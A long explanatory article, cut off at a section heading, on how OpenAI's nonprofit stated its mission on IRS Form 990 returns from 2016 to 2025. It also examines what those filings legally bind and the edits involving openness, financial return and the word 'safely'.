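# OpenAI's mission statement in its IRS filings, 2016 to 2025

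## What Form 990 asks about a charity's mission, and what the answer binds

A nonprofit controls OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The nonprofit states its mission every year on Form 990, the public information return that most US tax-exempt organizations file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The statement had six different wordings across the returns for 2016 to 2024. The last, on a return that chief executive Sam Altman signed in November 2025, is a single sentence. It lacks the word "safely", which OpenAI had included on its returns for 2022 and 2023, and the omission drew wide coverage in February 2026. That month the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the wordings in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* and wrote that the mission field has "actual legal weight". Whether it does depends on what the IRS asks for on the form and on who could hold OpenAI to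 the answer.

OpenAI's founders incorporated the nonprofit OpenAI Inc. in Delaware in 2015. It is exempt from tax under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers charities. In 2019 it set up a capped-profit subsidiary, OpenAI, L.P., to raise money for computing power and staff. The cap limited what investors and employees could earn, and any profit above it belonged to the nonprofit, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement by turning the for-profit side into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation on October 28 and kept control through a special class of shares, which lets its board appoint and remove the company's directors.

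### The return and its readers

Form 990 is an information return, used for disclosure and not for calculating tax. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), a tax-exempt organization must generally file it if it has gross receipts of at least $200,000 or total assets of at least $500,000. Smaller organizations can file a shorter form or an electronic notice. Churches need not file, and private foundations, which are typically funded by one family or company, file a different form. OpenAI's nonprofit reported gross receipts of $691,271 and assets of $14.7 million for 2024, so it exceeded both thresholds. After the restructuring, some commentators suggested that it had become a private foundation. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, concludes that it still qualifies as a public charity, which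 means it continues to file Form 990.

Those sums look small for OpenAI because they cover only the nonprofit. With a few exceptions, the IRS does not let a charity merge a separate company's accounts into its Form 990. A charity does report its share of a partnership's results, but OpenAI stated that its share of the for-profit entities' income or loss for 2024 was zero. The mission on the return is also the nonprofit's.

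The charity must let anyone inspect the return, and must also either supply copies on request or post it online. Only certain details about contributors stay private. ProPublica, a news organization, collects the returns for 2016 to 2024 on its *Openai Inc* page. The IRS warns filers that some people rely on Form 990 as their main or only source of information about an organization, and that is roughly what happened in February 2026.

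An officer must sign the return, declaring under penalties of perjury that they have examined it and believe it to be true, correct and complete. Altman signed the return for 2024. According to OpenAI, an audit committee made up solely of independent directors reviews and approves the form, and every director receives a copy before it goes to the IRS. The board therefore received the one-sentence mission before it became public.

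### The lines that concern the mission

The IRS asks for the mission in two places, Part I line 1 and Part III line 1. The two lines have different rules, but OpenAI entered the same text in both on its returns for 2020 and 2024.

On line 1 of Part I, the summary page, the filer describes either its mission or its most significant activities of the year, "whichever the organization wishes to highlight", according to the IRS instructions. The description does not need board approval. A food bank, for example, could write that it served two million meals without mentioning its mission.

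On Part III, line 1, the IRS asks an organization to give its mission as it appears in its mission statement or as its governing body has otherwise adopted it. If the governing body has neither adopted nor ratified a mission, the organization must enter "None". By entering a mission, OpenAI therefore represents to the IRS that its board has adopted or ratified one.

The IRS asks the filer to describe the mission briefly. Its instructions for the line do not call for the board's exact text, the date of adoption or a copy of the resolution. New wording on the return is therefore weak evidence that the board voted for a new mission. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 shows how loosely a filer can word its mission. Both mission lines refer to advancing "digital intelligence". Further down the same page, OpenAI says its mission is to develop artificial general intelligence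 (AGI) that benefits humanity, and it defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

That second version comes from the program description, Part III line 4a, where the organization reports what it did during the year. The IRS asks for accomplishments in each of the three largest programs by expense, with measurements where possible, such as clients served, days of care or publications issued. For research and other intangible work, it asks for the objectives for the year and the longer term. OpenAI puts everything into one entry, which reports the charity's own expenses but mostly describes the achievements of companies it controls. For 2020 it reported program expenses of $10.9 million, including $10.25 million in grants, yet most of the text concerns GPT-3 and other research by the capped-profit company. For 2024 it reported $7.7 million,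 including $7.6 million in grants, and the text again focuses on the for-profit entities' models and safety work.

On Part VI line 4, the organization must say whether it has made significant changes to its governing documents since it filed its last return. Those documents are the bylaws and the certificate of incorporation, which is filed with Delaware and sets the nonprofit's legal purpose. The IRS lists a change to the "exempt purposes or mission" first among its examples, but the change must be in the governing documents. The IRS tells filers to leave out a policy that the board adopted or changed by resolution if the resolution did not change the certificate or bylaws, and it gives a conflict-of-interest policy as an example. The same would seem to apply to a mission statement kept outside both documents.

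It follows that a charity can rewrite its mission lines from top to bottom and still truthfully answer "No" on Part VI line 4. Part III does include questions about change, but they concern new programs and changes in how the organization runs its programs. No line on the form requires a filer to explain why this year's mission reads differently from last year's. (These are the instructions for 2025 returns, but the questions themselves have the same wording on OpenAI's returns for 2020 and 2024.)

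OpenAI answered "No" for 2020, a year in which it made small edits to the mission lines, and "Yes" for 2024. In Schedule O, the attachment for written explanations of answers given elsewhere on the form, it reported one change for 2024, the nonprofit's new name. The IRS asks only for changes made before the end of the tax year, but the name changed ten months after 2024 ended, so OpenAI evidently took the question to cover changes up to the filing date. On that reading, it should also have reported any change made by then to the certificate's statement of purpose. Taken at face value, then, the return shows no change to the nonprofit's legal purpose, even though it cut the mission to one sentence.

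### The tax year and the date of signing

Each OpenAI return covers one calendar year, called the tax year, and OpenAI signs the return about eleven months after that year ends. For example, Chris Clark, then chief operating officer and secretary, signed the return for tax year 2020 on November 15, 2021.

The IRS allows this delay. Organizations that report by calendar year have until the following May 15 to file, and an automatic extension gives them six more months. Altman signed the 2024 return on Monday, November 17, 2025, which was the extended deadline because the 15th was a Saturday and the IRS moves weekend deadlines to the next business day.

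The gap between the tax year and the filing makes it hard to date a mission statement. The IRS asks for information for the tax year unless it specifies otherwise, and it specifies no other date for the mission lines, but filers complete them long afterwards. OpenAI's return for 2024 mixes the two periods. It bears the name OpenAI Foundation, which the nonprofit did not have in 2024, and it describes the capped-profit structure, which OpenAI had already replaced when Altman signed the return. The return therefore establishes that OpenAI gave the IRS the one-sentence mission in November 2025, but not that OpenAI changed its mission in 2024.

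### Three strengths of commitment

OpenAI has stated its mission as a description on a tax return, as a purpose in its certificate of incorporation, and as a promise to a state attorney general. These documents differ greatly in how binding they are.

The IRS can penalize an organization for a return that is late, incomplete or incorrect. On the scale for 2025 returns, a charity with OpenAI's 2024 receipts would face $25 a day, up to $13,000. Organizations with receipts above about $1.3 million face $130 a day, up to $65,000. A person who is responsible for the failure and ignores an IRS deadline to correct it can owe $10 a day, and a fraudulent return can bring fines or prison. An officer who knowingly entered a mission that the board had never adopted would have reason to worry. A charity that states its mission honestly and then falls short of it has not, for that reason, filed a false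 return, and it can word the mission differently the following year.

Willison argues that the IRS can use the mission field to judge whether the organization is keeping to its mission and deserves its exemption. A Treasury regulation, the IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), sets out an organizational test and an operational test for exemption. An organization that fails either one is not exempt.

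To pass the organizational test, an organization's founding document must limit it to exempt purposes, such as charitable, scientific or educational ones, and must not expressly empower it to do other things on any substantial scale. The stated purposes may be narrower than those in the statute but not broader, and the organization's assets must remain dedicated to exempt purposes if it dissolves. An organization whose articles are too broad fails the test even if all its work has been charitable and its members give assurances about their intentions. The regulation defines the articles as the written instrument that creates the organization, so a Form 990 filed years later is not part of them.

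The operational test concerns conduct. The organization must engage primarily in activities that accomplish exempt purposes, and no more than an insubstantial part of its activities may serve other purposes. Its earnings must not go to insiders, and it must serve the public rather than private interests. In one of the regulation's examples, an art museum with an independent board shows the work of promising local artists, offers all of it for sale and gives the artists 90 percent of the proceeds. The museum promotes the arts but fails the test because the artists benefit too much, a conclusion an examiner could reach without reading its mission statement.

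By these tests, Willison's remark is partly right. The IRS receives the mission lines in a document signed under penalties of perjury, and an examiner could sensibly compare them with the program description. Whether a charity operates consistently with its stated exempt purposes is also a legal question, and the Nonprofit Law Blog's *501(c)(3) Operational Test* gives it as the first step in checking compliance. But the legal test uses the purposes stated in the articles of organization, whereas Willison uses the tax return. He also quotes the prompt from Part I line 1, which a charity may answer without stating its mission.

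Another passage in the IRS regulation counts against his argument. An organization that is in fact organized and operated for exempt purposes qualifies for exemption, whatever purpose it named in its application. For example, a group that applied as an educational organization can still qualify if it turns out to be a charitable one. If the application doesn't bind an organization to the purpose it named, a line on an annual return can hardly do so.

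Neither test requires a charity to mention safety. Advancing science counts as a charitable purpose whether or not safety is mentioned. "Testing for public safety" is also an exempt purpose, but the regulation uses the phrase for work such as checking whether electrical products are safe for consumers. Removing "safely" from the mission lines, with the certificate and the activities unchanged, would not by itself make OpenAI fail either test. What a charity writes in the mission field carries some weight as evidence, but these rules don't oblige the charity to follow it.

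The certificate of incorporation does bind the charity. The IRS can deny or withdraw tax exemption if the purposes in the certificate go beyond the exempt ones, but it accepts any exempt purpose. State attorneys general can enforce the particular purpose that a charity has adopted. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI lists the state's powers to supervise charitable trusts, ensure that charities comply with their articles of incorporation, and protect charitable assets. These powers extend to nonprofits incorporated elsewhere that do business or hold assets in California, as OpenAI's does. The attorney general can investigate a charity and take its directors to court. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also owe duties of loyalty and care under Delaware law, and the memorandum requires them to act to further the mission.

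The attorneys general of both states, Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware, have asserted this authority over OpenAI. In a letter to its board about recent deaths connected with chatbot use, they wrote that safe deployment is "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it, MLex reported. They based this duty on the charity's mission, not on a tax return.

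A nonprofit can still amend the purpose in its certificate. OpenAI reported for 2024 that the nonprofit's members approve changes to its governing documents and that its members are its directors, so the same people fill both roles in the decision. They would, however, have to file the amendment with Delaware and report it on Part VI, line 4 of Form 990, whereas they can reword the form's mission line without noting the change.

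OpenAI has less freedom over what it promised California. In the memorandum, dated October 27, 2025, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI made commitments on governance and safety. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. The nonprofit must also give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any change in the company's mission. The terms apply only to the two parties, which leaves enforcement to the state and gives donors and users no evident claim of their own. Bonta's consent depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told his office, and he expressly reserved all his other rights. According to Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, Jennings obtained comparable commitments for Delaware in a Statement of No Objection, including advance notice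 of major governance changes.

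## The filings for 2016 to 2020: advancing digital intelligence and sharing the work

OpenAI entered the same three sentences on both mission lines of its return for 2016. In the first, it gave its goal as advancing "digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and it described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the second, it said that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to spread AI's benefits as widely and evenly as possible. In the third, it said that it was trying to build AI "as part of a larger community" and wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". Siviq, a website that republishes data from nonprofits' returns, has the full text, which is missing apostrophes.

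OpenAI (2015) had already given its goal as advancing digital intelligence when it announced its founding that December, before the 2016 return. It kept all three sentences for 2017, cut the one on openness for 2018, changed nothing for 2019 and edited a few words for 2020, so the five returns contain three wordings. Willison, who compared the mission text on all nine returns, lists no edits for 2017 or 2019.

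| Part of the mission | 2016 and 2017 | 2018 and 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should benefit | "humanity as a whole" | "humanity as a whole" | "humanity" |
| Money | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | same | same |
| Safety | "help the world build safe AI technology" | same | same |
| Distribution of benefits | "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" | same | same |
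| Community and open sharing | present | absent | absent |
| Who is speaking | "We think" | "We think" | "OpenAI believes" |

### What OpenAI took on in 2016

The 2016 text is worded almost entirely as aims, with terms such as "goal", "trying" and "wanted". An organization can fall short of an aim without betraying it, so it is useful to ask what OpenAI could have done that would plainly conflict with each clause.

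"Digital intelligence" is the loosest of the terms. OpenAI did not define it on the return, and it covers almost any AI research, from a program that plays one video game to a system that can do most human work. OpenAI could meet this part of the goal just by doing research. It reported on its 2016 return that it had set up a research team that year, launched a beta version of Gym (a toolkit for training and comparing AI agents), published nearly half a dozen papers and held a machine-learning conference. It would have broken the clause only if it had stopped advancing AI, for example by switching entirely to making grants in some other field.

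The phrase "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" sets a stricter test because it requires a comparison. Suppose OpenAI had to choose between research it expected to help people everywhere and research it expected to help mainly a few large buyers. Choosing the second would have gone against the clause. An honest forecast that proved wrong would not have breached it, because the clause concerns what is likely. An outsider would have difficulty showing a breach without knowing which alternatives OpenAI had rejected and why.

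OpenAI met its description of itself as free from the need for financial return as long as it could choose projects without considering whether they would make money. Contributions made this possible, supplying 99.8 percent of the nonprofit's revenue in 2016 and 99.9 percent in 2018, according to ProPublica's figures. The clause did not rule out all financial obligations. At the end of 2017, the nonprofit owed about $3.0 million to its own officers, directors or key employees, according to the 2018 return data in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. This debt had to be repaid, but it did not require the work to make money. OpenAI would have broken the clause by coming to depend on investors, who would have wanted the work to be profitable.

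In the safety clause, OpenAI's stated role was to "help the world build safe AI technology." It could do this by publishing safety research or advising governments, without ever building a powerful system. It reported building a safety team in 2016. On its return for 2018, it reported that Jack Clark, its policy director, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder, had each testified before Congress about shared ethical norms and the need for government to measure and forecast AI's progress. Keeping a safety method secret to gain an edge over other laboratories would have clearly breached the clause. The word "safe" described the technology that the world should end up with, and OpenAI did not say here how cautiously it would release its own systems.

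The clause on benefits sets two standards, wide distribution and even distribution, which can conflict. A free chatbot that a billion people use spreads the benefits widely, but not evenly if most of the gains go to people who are already rich. OpenAI could have served both standards by giving away code and research, or by directing profits to the public. Reserving its best systems for a few customers, or letting a small group of owners keep most of the proceeds, would have worked against both. The words "as possible" left OpenAI to judge how much it could give.

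### The sharing pledge and its removal

The phrase "plans and capabilities" is only partly clear. OpenAI could share its plans by publishing a research agenda, but sharing capabilities could mean either telling people what its systems can do or handing the systems over. OpenAI did not mention code, data or trained models on the mission lines. "Along the way" is clearer, since it means sharing during the work and not only at the end. Training a major system in secret and revealing it years later would have broken the pledge on any reading. Working in isolation from other researchers would have broken the part about a "larger community".

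OpenAI also made the pledge to California. Its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with the state's charity registry under penalty of perjury, describes OpenAI's goals in almost the same words, including the hope of building AI within a larger community and the wish to share openly. The attached certificate of incorporation commits OpenAI only to seeking to open-source technology "when applicable".

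Both mission lines of the return for 2018 omit the sentence on community and sharing. OpenAI gave no reason, and the form did not require one. In that year's *Schedule O*, the attachment for explanations, OpenAI explained why a $20 million gift fell in different years in its tax return and its accounts, but it did not mention the mission. It also answered "No" when asked whether it had made significant changes to its governing documents.

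Chris Clark signed the 2018 return on November 15, 2019, so OpenAI could have dropped the sentence at any time up to then. Between the end of 2018 and that date, it went through a very public argument about openness.

The argument was about GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. *Better language models and their implications*, published on February 14, 2019, announced the model and said OpenAI would not release the trained version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model, and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. According to the digital-rights group EFF, OpenAI held back the fully trained model, the training code and the full dataset.

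Over the following months OpenAI released larger versions in stages and studied how people used them. In November it released the full model and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" (The Verge, 2019). By then others had replicated the work. OpenAI published the code and the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It said larger language models had come out since August, but that it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case of a staged release.

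Critics attacked the decision as soon as OpenAI announced it. EFF took no firm position on withholding the model, but it thought the release strategy could have been much better and warned of the risks of hinting at dangers without evidence. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, described the debate and the news coverage that followed, much of it about research becoming "too dangerous to release". Some other groups made similar choices. According to OpenAI's timeline, the AI company Hugging Face decided against releasing the large GPT-2 model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI also held back the large versions of GROVER, their similar system.

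Whether OpenAI broke its sharing pledge over GPT-2 depends on what it meant by "capabilities". If it meant keeping people informed, OpenAI kept the pledge, because the same announcement told the public what the model could do and why OpenAI was holding it back. If it meant handing over its systems, OpenAI was about nine months late with this one. The delay also had some basis in the rest of the mission, because a laboratory that wants to help the world build safe AI has a reason not to release a tool it believes is dangerous. Both aims had been on the return since 2016, and with GPT-2, OpenAI had to choose between them.

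OpenAI may have cut the sentence because of GPT-2, but the timing doesn't establish this. It signed the return without the pledge in November 2019, the same month that it finally released the full model. It also had an earlier reason, having already warned in its April 2018 Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. By November 2019 it had also set up a for-profit subsidiary, which gave it commercial reasons for secrecy. Nothing on the return favors one of these explanations over the others.

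The pledge would have been harder to reconcile with GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. OpenAI reported on that year's return that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2, and that it had given selected developers access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. Developers could build GPT-3's abilities into their apps, but OpenAI reviewed every app before it went live. Developers with API access can use a model but cannot copy or inspect it. OpenAI still shared other work in 2020, including Microscope, a set of visualizations meant to help researchers understand what happens inside neural networks, but it no longer had a general statement about sharing against which people could judge a closed release.

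Even without the sentence, the mission lines gave OpenAI some reason to be open. It still wanted to help the world build safe AI, which it could hardly do without sharing what it had learned. But after the deletion, openness was only a means to other aims, so OpenAI could set it aside when it judged that secrecy served those aims better.

### The edits for 2020

In its filing for 2020, OpenAI cut "as a whole" from "benefit humanity as a whole" and replaced "We think" with "OpenAI believes". Neither edit meaningfully changes a commitment.

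The phrase "as a whole" could arguably exclude a technology that helped one country at the expense of others, since it would benefit only part of humanity. But the phrase could also refer to the total benefit, so that large gains for some people could outweigh losses for others. On that reading, removing it would slightly strengthen the goal. Either way, OpenAI kept the clause about distributing the benefits widely and evenly, which addresses the same concern more directly. It had also said "all of humanity" in its public statement of the mission in March 2019, so the cut does not look like the start of a retreat from that goal.

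The sentence that begins "OpenAI believes" gives an opinion about the importance of AI in the 21st century, rather than a promise OpenAI could keep or break. It also contains a grammatical error, since "OpenAI believes" is followed by "want to help" instead of "wants to help". Someone seems to have replaced a pronoun with "OpenAI" without correcting the second verb, and a board that debated the text would probably not have approved it in that state.

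The new subject, "OpenAI", could refer to either of two organizations. When OpenAI (2019) announced its subsidiary in March 2019, it said that "in this post and elsewhere" the name "OpenAI" would now refer to OpenAI LP, the for-profit company, and that it would call the charity "OpenAI Nonprofit". On the return, "OpenAI" must mean the charity, because the charity was the filer. A reader who followed the company's own usage would wrongly conclude that the for-profit, which had investors, was describing itself as free of any need for financial return.

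### "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" after 2019

OpenAI kept the clause on financial return in its filings for 2019 and 2020, when it already controlled the capped-profit subsidiary. It had created the subsidiary because it needed more money than it expected donations to supply. In the March 2019 announcement, it said that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing, staff and supercomputers, and that it wanted to "increase our ability to raise capital". According to its tax returns, the nonprofit's spending on cloud computing rose from $2.3 million in 2016 to $30.6 million in 2018, when computing took up well over half of its budget.

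Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and any further profit on that stake would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it expected lower caps in later rounds.

One could defend the clause as a description of the nonprofit alone. The IRS asks for the filer's mission, and the filer was OpenAI Inc., which had no investors of its own. ProPublica's figures show no revenue from program services in any year from 2016 to 2020, so the charity did not depend on selling its work. It was arguably under less financial pressure than before, because the expensive research had moved out of the nonprofit. Its expenses fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019.

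OpenAI also took steps to stop the subsidiary's investors from steering the charity. According to the March 2019 announcement, every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. According to 2020 return data republished by Siviq, OpenAI told the IRS that the partnership agreement had to "give priority to exempt purposes over maximizing profits" and that the company's contracts with the charity had to be at arm's length or on terms better for the charity.

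The argument against the clause is that it no longer described what people meant by OpenAI. The nonprofit went from 113 employees in 2018 to 11 in 2020. The subsidiary, which launched with around 100 people, employed most of the staff and took over the research program. Before 2019 no one had a claim to a financial return, but OpenAI then promised a limited one to the investors whose money paid for its computing. The investors accepted that their returns came second, but that ranking was necessary only because their claim could compete with another.

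In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI said that it planned no joint ventures with for-profit organizations and did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It answered "No" on its returns for 2016 and 2018 when asked whether it had invested in or taken part in a joint venture or similar arrangement with a taxable entity, and "Yes" on its return for 2020. In March 2019 it still said that it was concentrating on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to create a financial return only after it had built safe AGI, but the next year it was offering developers access to GPT-3.

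On the day of the announcement, Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) wrote that OpenAI had decided to "cease being a nonprofit" and asked what the switch meant for its mission. This was legally wrong, since the charity still existed and controlled the company, but the objection has lasted. In *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, petitioners told California's attorney general that OpenAI had soon abandoned its charitable mission and steadily reduced the influence of the nonprofit's controls. Elon Musk, who left the nonprofit's board in February 2018, sued OpenAI on similar grounds. A judge dismissed his case after a jury found that he had filed too late, Fortune (2026) reported. The dismissal therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its founding commitments.

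In the tax return, the clause probably describes only the nonprofit, since a charity reports its own mission and this one had no need to earn a financial return. But OpenAI undercut that reading further down the same page. In the program description for 2020, it presented the subsidiary's models as "the Organization's" research accomplishments and wrote that "the Organization" had developed the API. If "the Organization" built GPT-3, then it was working with investors' money and owed them a share of any success. OpenAI took credit for the research as a single enterprise while describing only the charity's finances. The clause was accurate about the filer, but it would have misled a reader who wanted to know how OpenAI paid for its work.

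### The other mission on the 2020 return

In the program description for 2020, as already noted, OpenAI gave its mission as developing AGI that benefits humanity, not as advancing digital intelligence.

The two statements call for different conduct. A laboratory that published excellent safety research but never tried to build AGI would satisfy the mission lines and fail the program description. To satisfy the program description, it could build AGI with investors' money and sell it in a way that did people some good, while ignoring most of the mission lines' language about money and the even distribution of benefits. OpenAI also described its own role differently. On the mission lines it helped the world to build safe AI, while in the program description it seemed to be the developer, and the word "safe" did not appear.

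The program description is the closer of the two to what OpenAI was telling the public. In March 2019 OpenAI had said its mission was to make sure everyone gains from AGI, mainly by trying to build safe AGI itself and sharing the proceeds widely. In its program description for 2018, it had already reported releasing the Charter, which it called a statement of the principles it used to carry out its mission, though the mission lines on that return did not mention AGI either.

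A charity has to write a new program description every year because its work changes, but it can reuse its mission from the previous return. Most likely, OpenAI did this from 2017 to 2020, making small edits. If so, the mission lines for those years better reflect what OpenAI thought in 2015 than what it was trying to do when it signed each return. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois later told the Associated Press that the mission had remained constant. That may accurately describe the purpose OpenAI's leaders had in mind, but it does not fit a return that gives two different missions on one page.

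The spending on the 2020 return matches neither statement very well. A $10 million grant to UBI Charitable, an Oakland charity, made up most of the nonprofit's program expenses. The initials usually stand for universal basic income, which would suit the aim of spreading AI's benefits, but OpenAI listed the grant's purpose only as "Support". Most of the other grants were much smaller and went to groups such as Black Girls Code and the ACLU Foundation. OpenAI mentioned none of these grants in the program description.

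When Clark signed that return in November 2021, OpenAI had been describing its mission to the public in terms of AGI for more than three years.

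## The filings for 2021 to 2023: building general-purpose AI, and the arrival of "safely"

For its 2021 return, OpenAI rewrote most of the mission statement it had used, with small cuts, since 2016. Its mission was now to build "general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity", still "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI also wrote that AI could have "a profound, positive impact on the world", so "the companys goal" was to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" and to spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. The full text is on Intellispect, a website that republishes nonprofits' returns. For 2022, OpenAI added "safely" before "benefits humanity", and for 2023 it changed nothing.

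| Part of the mission | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label for the first sentence | "goal" | "mission" | "mission" |
| The work | "advance digital intelligence" | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence" | same |
| The benefit | "most likely to benefit humanity" | "benefits humanity" | "safely benefits humanity" |
| Money | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | same | same |
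| Belief about AI | "will help shape the 21st century" | "profound, positive impact on the world" | same |
| Safety | "help the world build safe AI technology" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | same |
| Whose goal | OpenAI's | "the companys goal" | "our goal" |

### From supporting others to building

The change from "goal" to "mission" makes no difference to the IRS, which asks for a mission whatever the filer calls it. But OpenAI kept the word "goal" for its second sentence, and the sentence it called its mission did not mention safety. A reader of the 2021 text could reasonably conclude that building beneficial AI was the mission, and that safe technology, responsible release and fair distribution were a lesser aim.

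Building general-purpose AI is a more demanding goal than advancing digital intelligence. A laboratory can advance digital intelligence by publishing papers, but it has to produce a working system to build general-purpose AI. "General-purpose" ordinarily describes AI that can handle many kinds of task, not just playing chess or reading X-rays. GPT-3, which could write essays and computer code, arguably met that description before OpenAI filed the return.

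OpenAI seems to have meant something more ambitious. In its program description for 2021, it described its mission as the development of AGI "that benefits humanity", which is close to the new text on the mission lines. In the 2022 description, it replaced AGI with "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and presented ChatGPT and its other releases as steps towards that. It apparently used the two terms for much the same thing. The Charter defines AGI, but OpenAI did not define "general-purpose" on the return, so nobody could tell from the filing when it would have achieved its mission.

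The edit made the two parts of the return more consistent. In its return for 2020, OpenAI had described itself as a helper on the mission lines and as a developer in the program description. In its return for 2021, it described itself as a developer in both.

OpenAI changed "most likely to benefit humanity" to "benefits humanity", removing both the probability and the comparison with other courses of action. Willison reads the new phrase as more confident. The phrase describes the AI that OpenAI hoped to build, so it does not claim that any existing system had benefited humanity.

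Read as a commitment, the new phrase is stricter about results but gives OpenAI more choice in how to achieve them. An AI that harmed humanity would be a failure even if OpenAI's forecast had been good, whereas the old wording allowed for an honest but mistaken forecast. OpenAI also no longer had to pick the most beneficial option available. Suppose it could release a model either free to schools or only to paying businesses, and expected the schools to gain far more. The old wording favored the schools, while the new wording would allow either choice as long as humanity benefited overall.

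OpenAI could have met its old safety aim, to "help the world build safe AI technology", through other people's work, but from 2021 the aim covered only what OpenAI itself developed and deployed. The clause on distribution also became narrower. OpenAI had wanted to spread "AI's benefits", meaning those of AI in general, but now it wrote "its benefits", which most naturally refers to the technology that OpenAI makes.

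"Deploy," meaning to put a system into use, was new to the mission lines. OpenAI was doing a good deal of this by the end of 2021. In its program description, it reported DALL-E, which generates images from text, and Codex, which turns ordinary language into code. It had also removed the waiting list for GPT-3, crediting progress on safeguards. Developers could now build Codex, as well as GPT-3, into apps that OpenAI reviewed and monitored for misuse.

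OpenAI gave a reason for releasing models besides selling them, writing that learning from real-world use was "a critical part of developing beneficial AI". The argument has some merit, since a laboratory can't anticipate everything that millions of people will try. But it also suits a company that earns money from access, and releasing models exposes the public to flaws the company hasn't found yet. The only limits on deployment in the mission lines were that OpenAI should do it "responsibly" and that the technology should be "safe".

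The charity could not have carried out this mission alone. It had six employees at the end of 2021 and spent $1.4 million that year, according to Intellispect. It spent $399,310 on premises and $75,000 on grants. Any general-purpose AI would have to come from the capped-profit subsidiary, which may explain why the phrase "the companys goal" appeared in a charity's tax return. Someone may have copied the sentence from text about the for-profit business. OpenAI changed the phrase to "our goal" the following year, but it was still unclear whether "our" meant the charity or the whole enterprise.

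OpenAI submitted the 2021 return on November 15, 2022, according to the header of *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), a schedule to that return. ChatGPT came out on November 30, so OpenAI did not rewrite its mission statement in response to ChatGPT's success. By then OpenAI had been offering its models to outside developers for more than two years, and the new wording described what it was already doing.

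### "Safely" appears on the return for 2022

OpenAI made three small edits for 2022. It added the abbreviation "AI" in brackets, changed "the companys" to "our" and inserted "safely", so that the mission became to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". It entered "See Schedule O" on both mission lines of the form and gave the full text twice in that attachment. It did not comment on "safely" there and does not appear to have explained the addition publicly elsewhere.

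The signing date is less certain than for other years because the public copy of the return has no legible date. The return names Chris Clark, by then secretary and treasurer, as the signing officer. OpenAI had an extension to November 15, 2023. CNBC had reported the return's figures by mid-December, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Arm Showed Revenue of $45,000 Last Year*. If OpenAI met its deadline and kept to its usual timetable, Clark signed in the autumn of 2023, when ChatGPT was almost a year old.

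Fortune (2024) described 2023 as a year that began with ChatGPT's soaring popularity and ended with Altman's brief removal after a clash with the board. OpenAI told the IRS that its board reviewed and approved the full Form 990 after a presentation by the secretary. Three directors had left by the end of May 2023, leaving Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. If the board approved the return that autumn, these six directors accepted the word "safely" shortly before their dispute over Altman.

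There is no good evidence that the addition of "safely" was connected to the board's removal of Altman. The board could have approved a long tax form without discussing that one word. The return was also due before the board removed Altman, which makes it less likely that the word was a response to the crisis.

OpenAI's program description for 2021 did not use "safe" or "safety", although it did mention "safeguards". The description for 2022 used "safety" six times and "safe" once. It described safety measures for DALL·E 2, a free tool to help developers detect undesired content, and continual new safety features for ChatGPT. It also stated that OpenAI's related organizations were legally bound to follow "uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit". Whoever revised the return added more about safety throughout, and the addition of "safely" to the mission lines was probably part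 of that work.

OpenAI's reason for the new emphasis is harder to establish. Far more people were using its products and asking about their risks, so it had an obvious reason to stress its precautions. The drafter may also have noticed that the second sentence mentioned safety but the opening one did not. Elsewhere on the form, OpenAI said it would adopt a whistleblower policy "as part of an overall governance update", which suggests it was reviewing its internal rules at the time. It did not link that review to the mission.

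Early press coverage gave OpenAI little reason to explain the new wording. CNBC focused on the contrast between the nonprofit's $44,485 in revenue and private investors' $86 billion valuation of OpenAI. The following year, Fortune used the next return to report Altman's pay. The word "safely" drew far more attention after OpenAI removed it.

### What "safely", "safe" and "responsibly" each add

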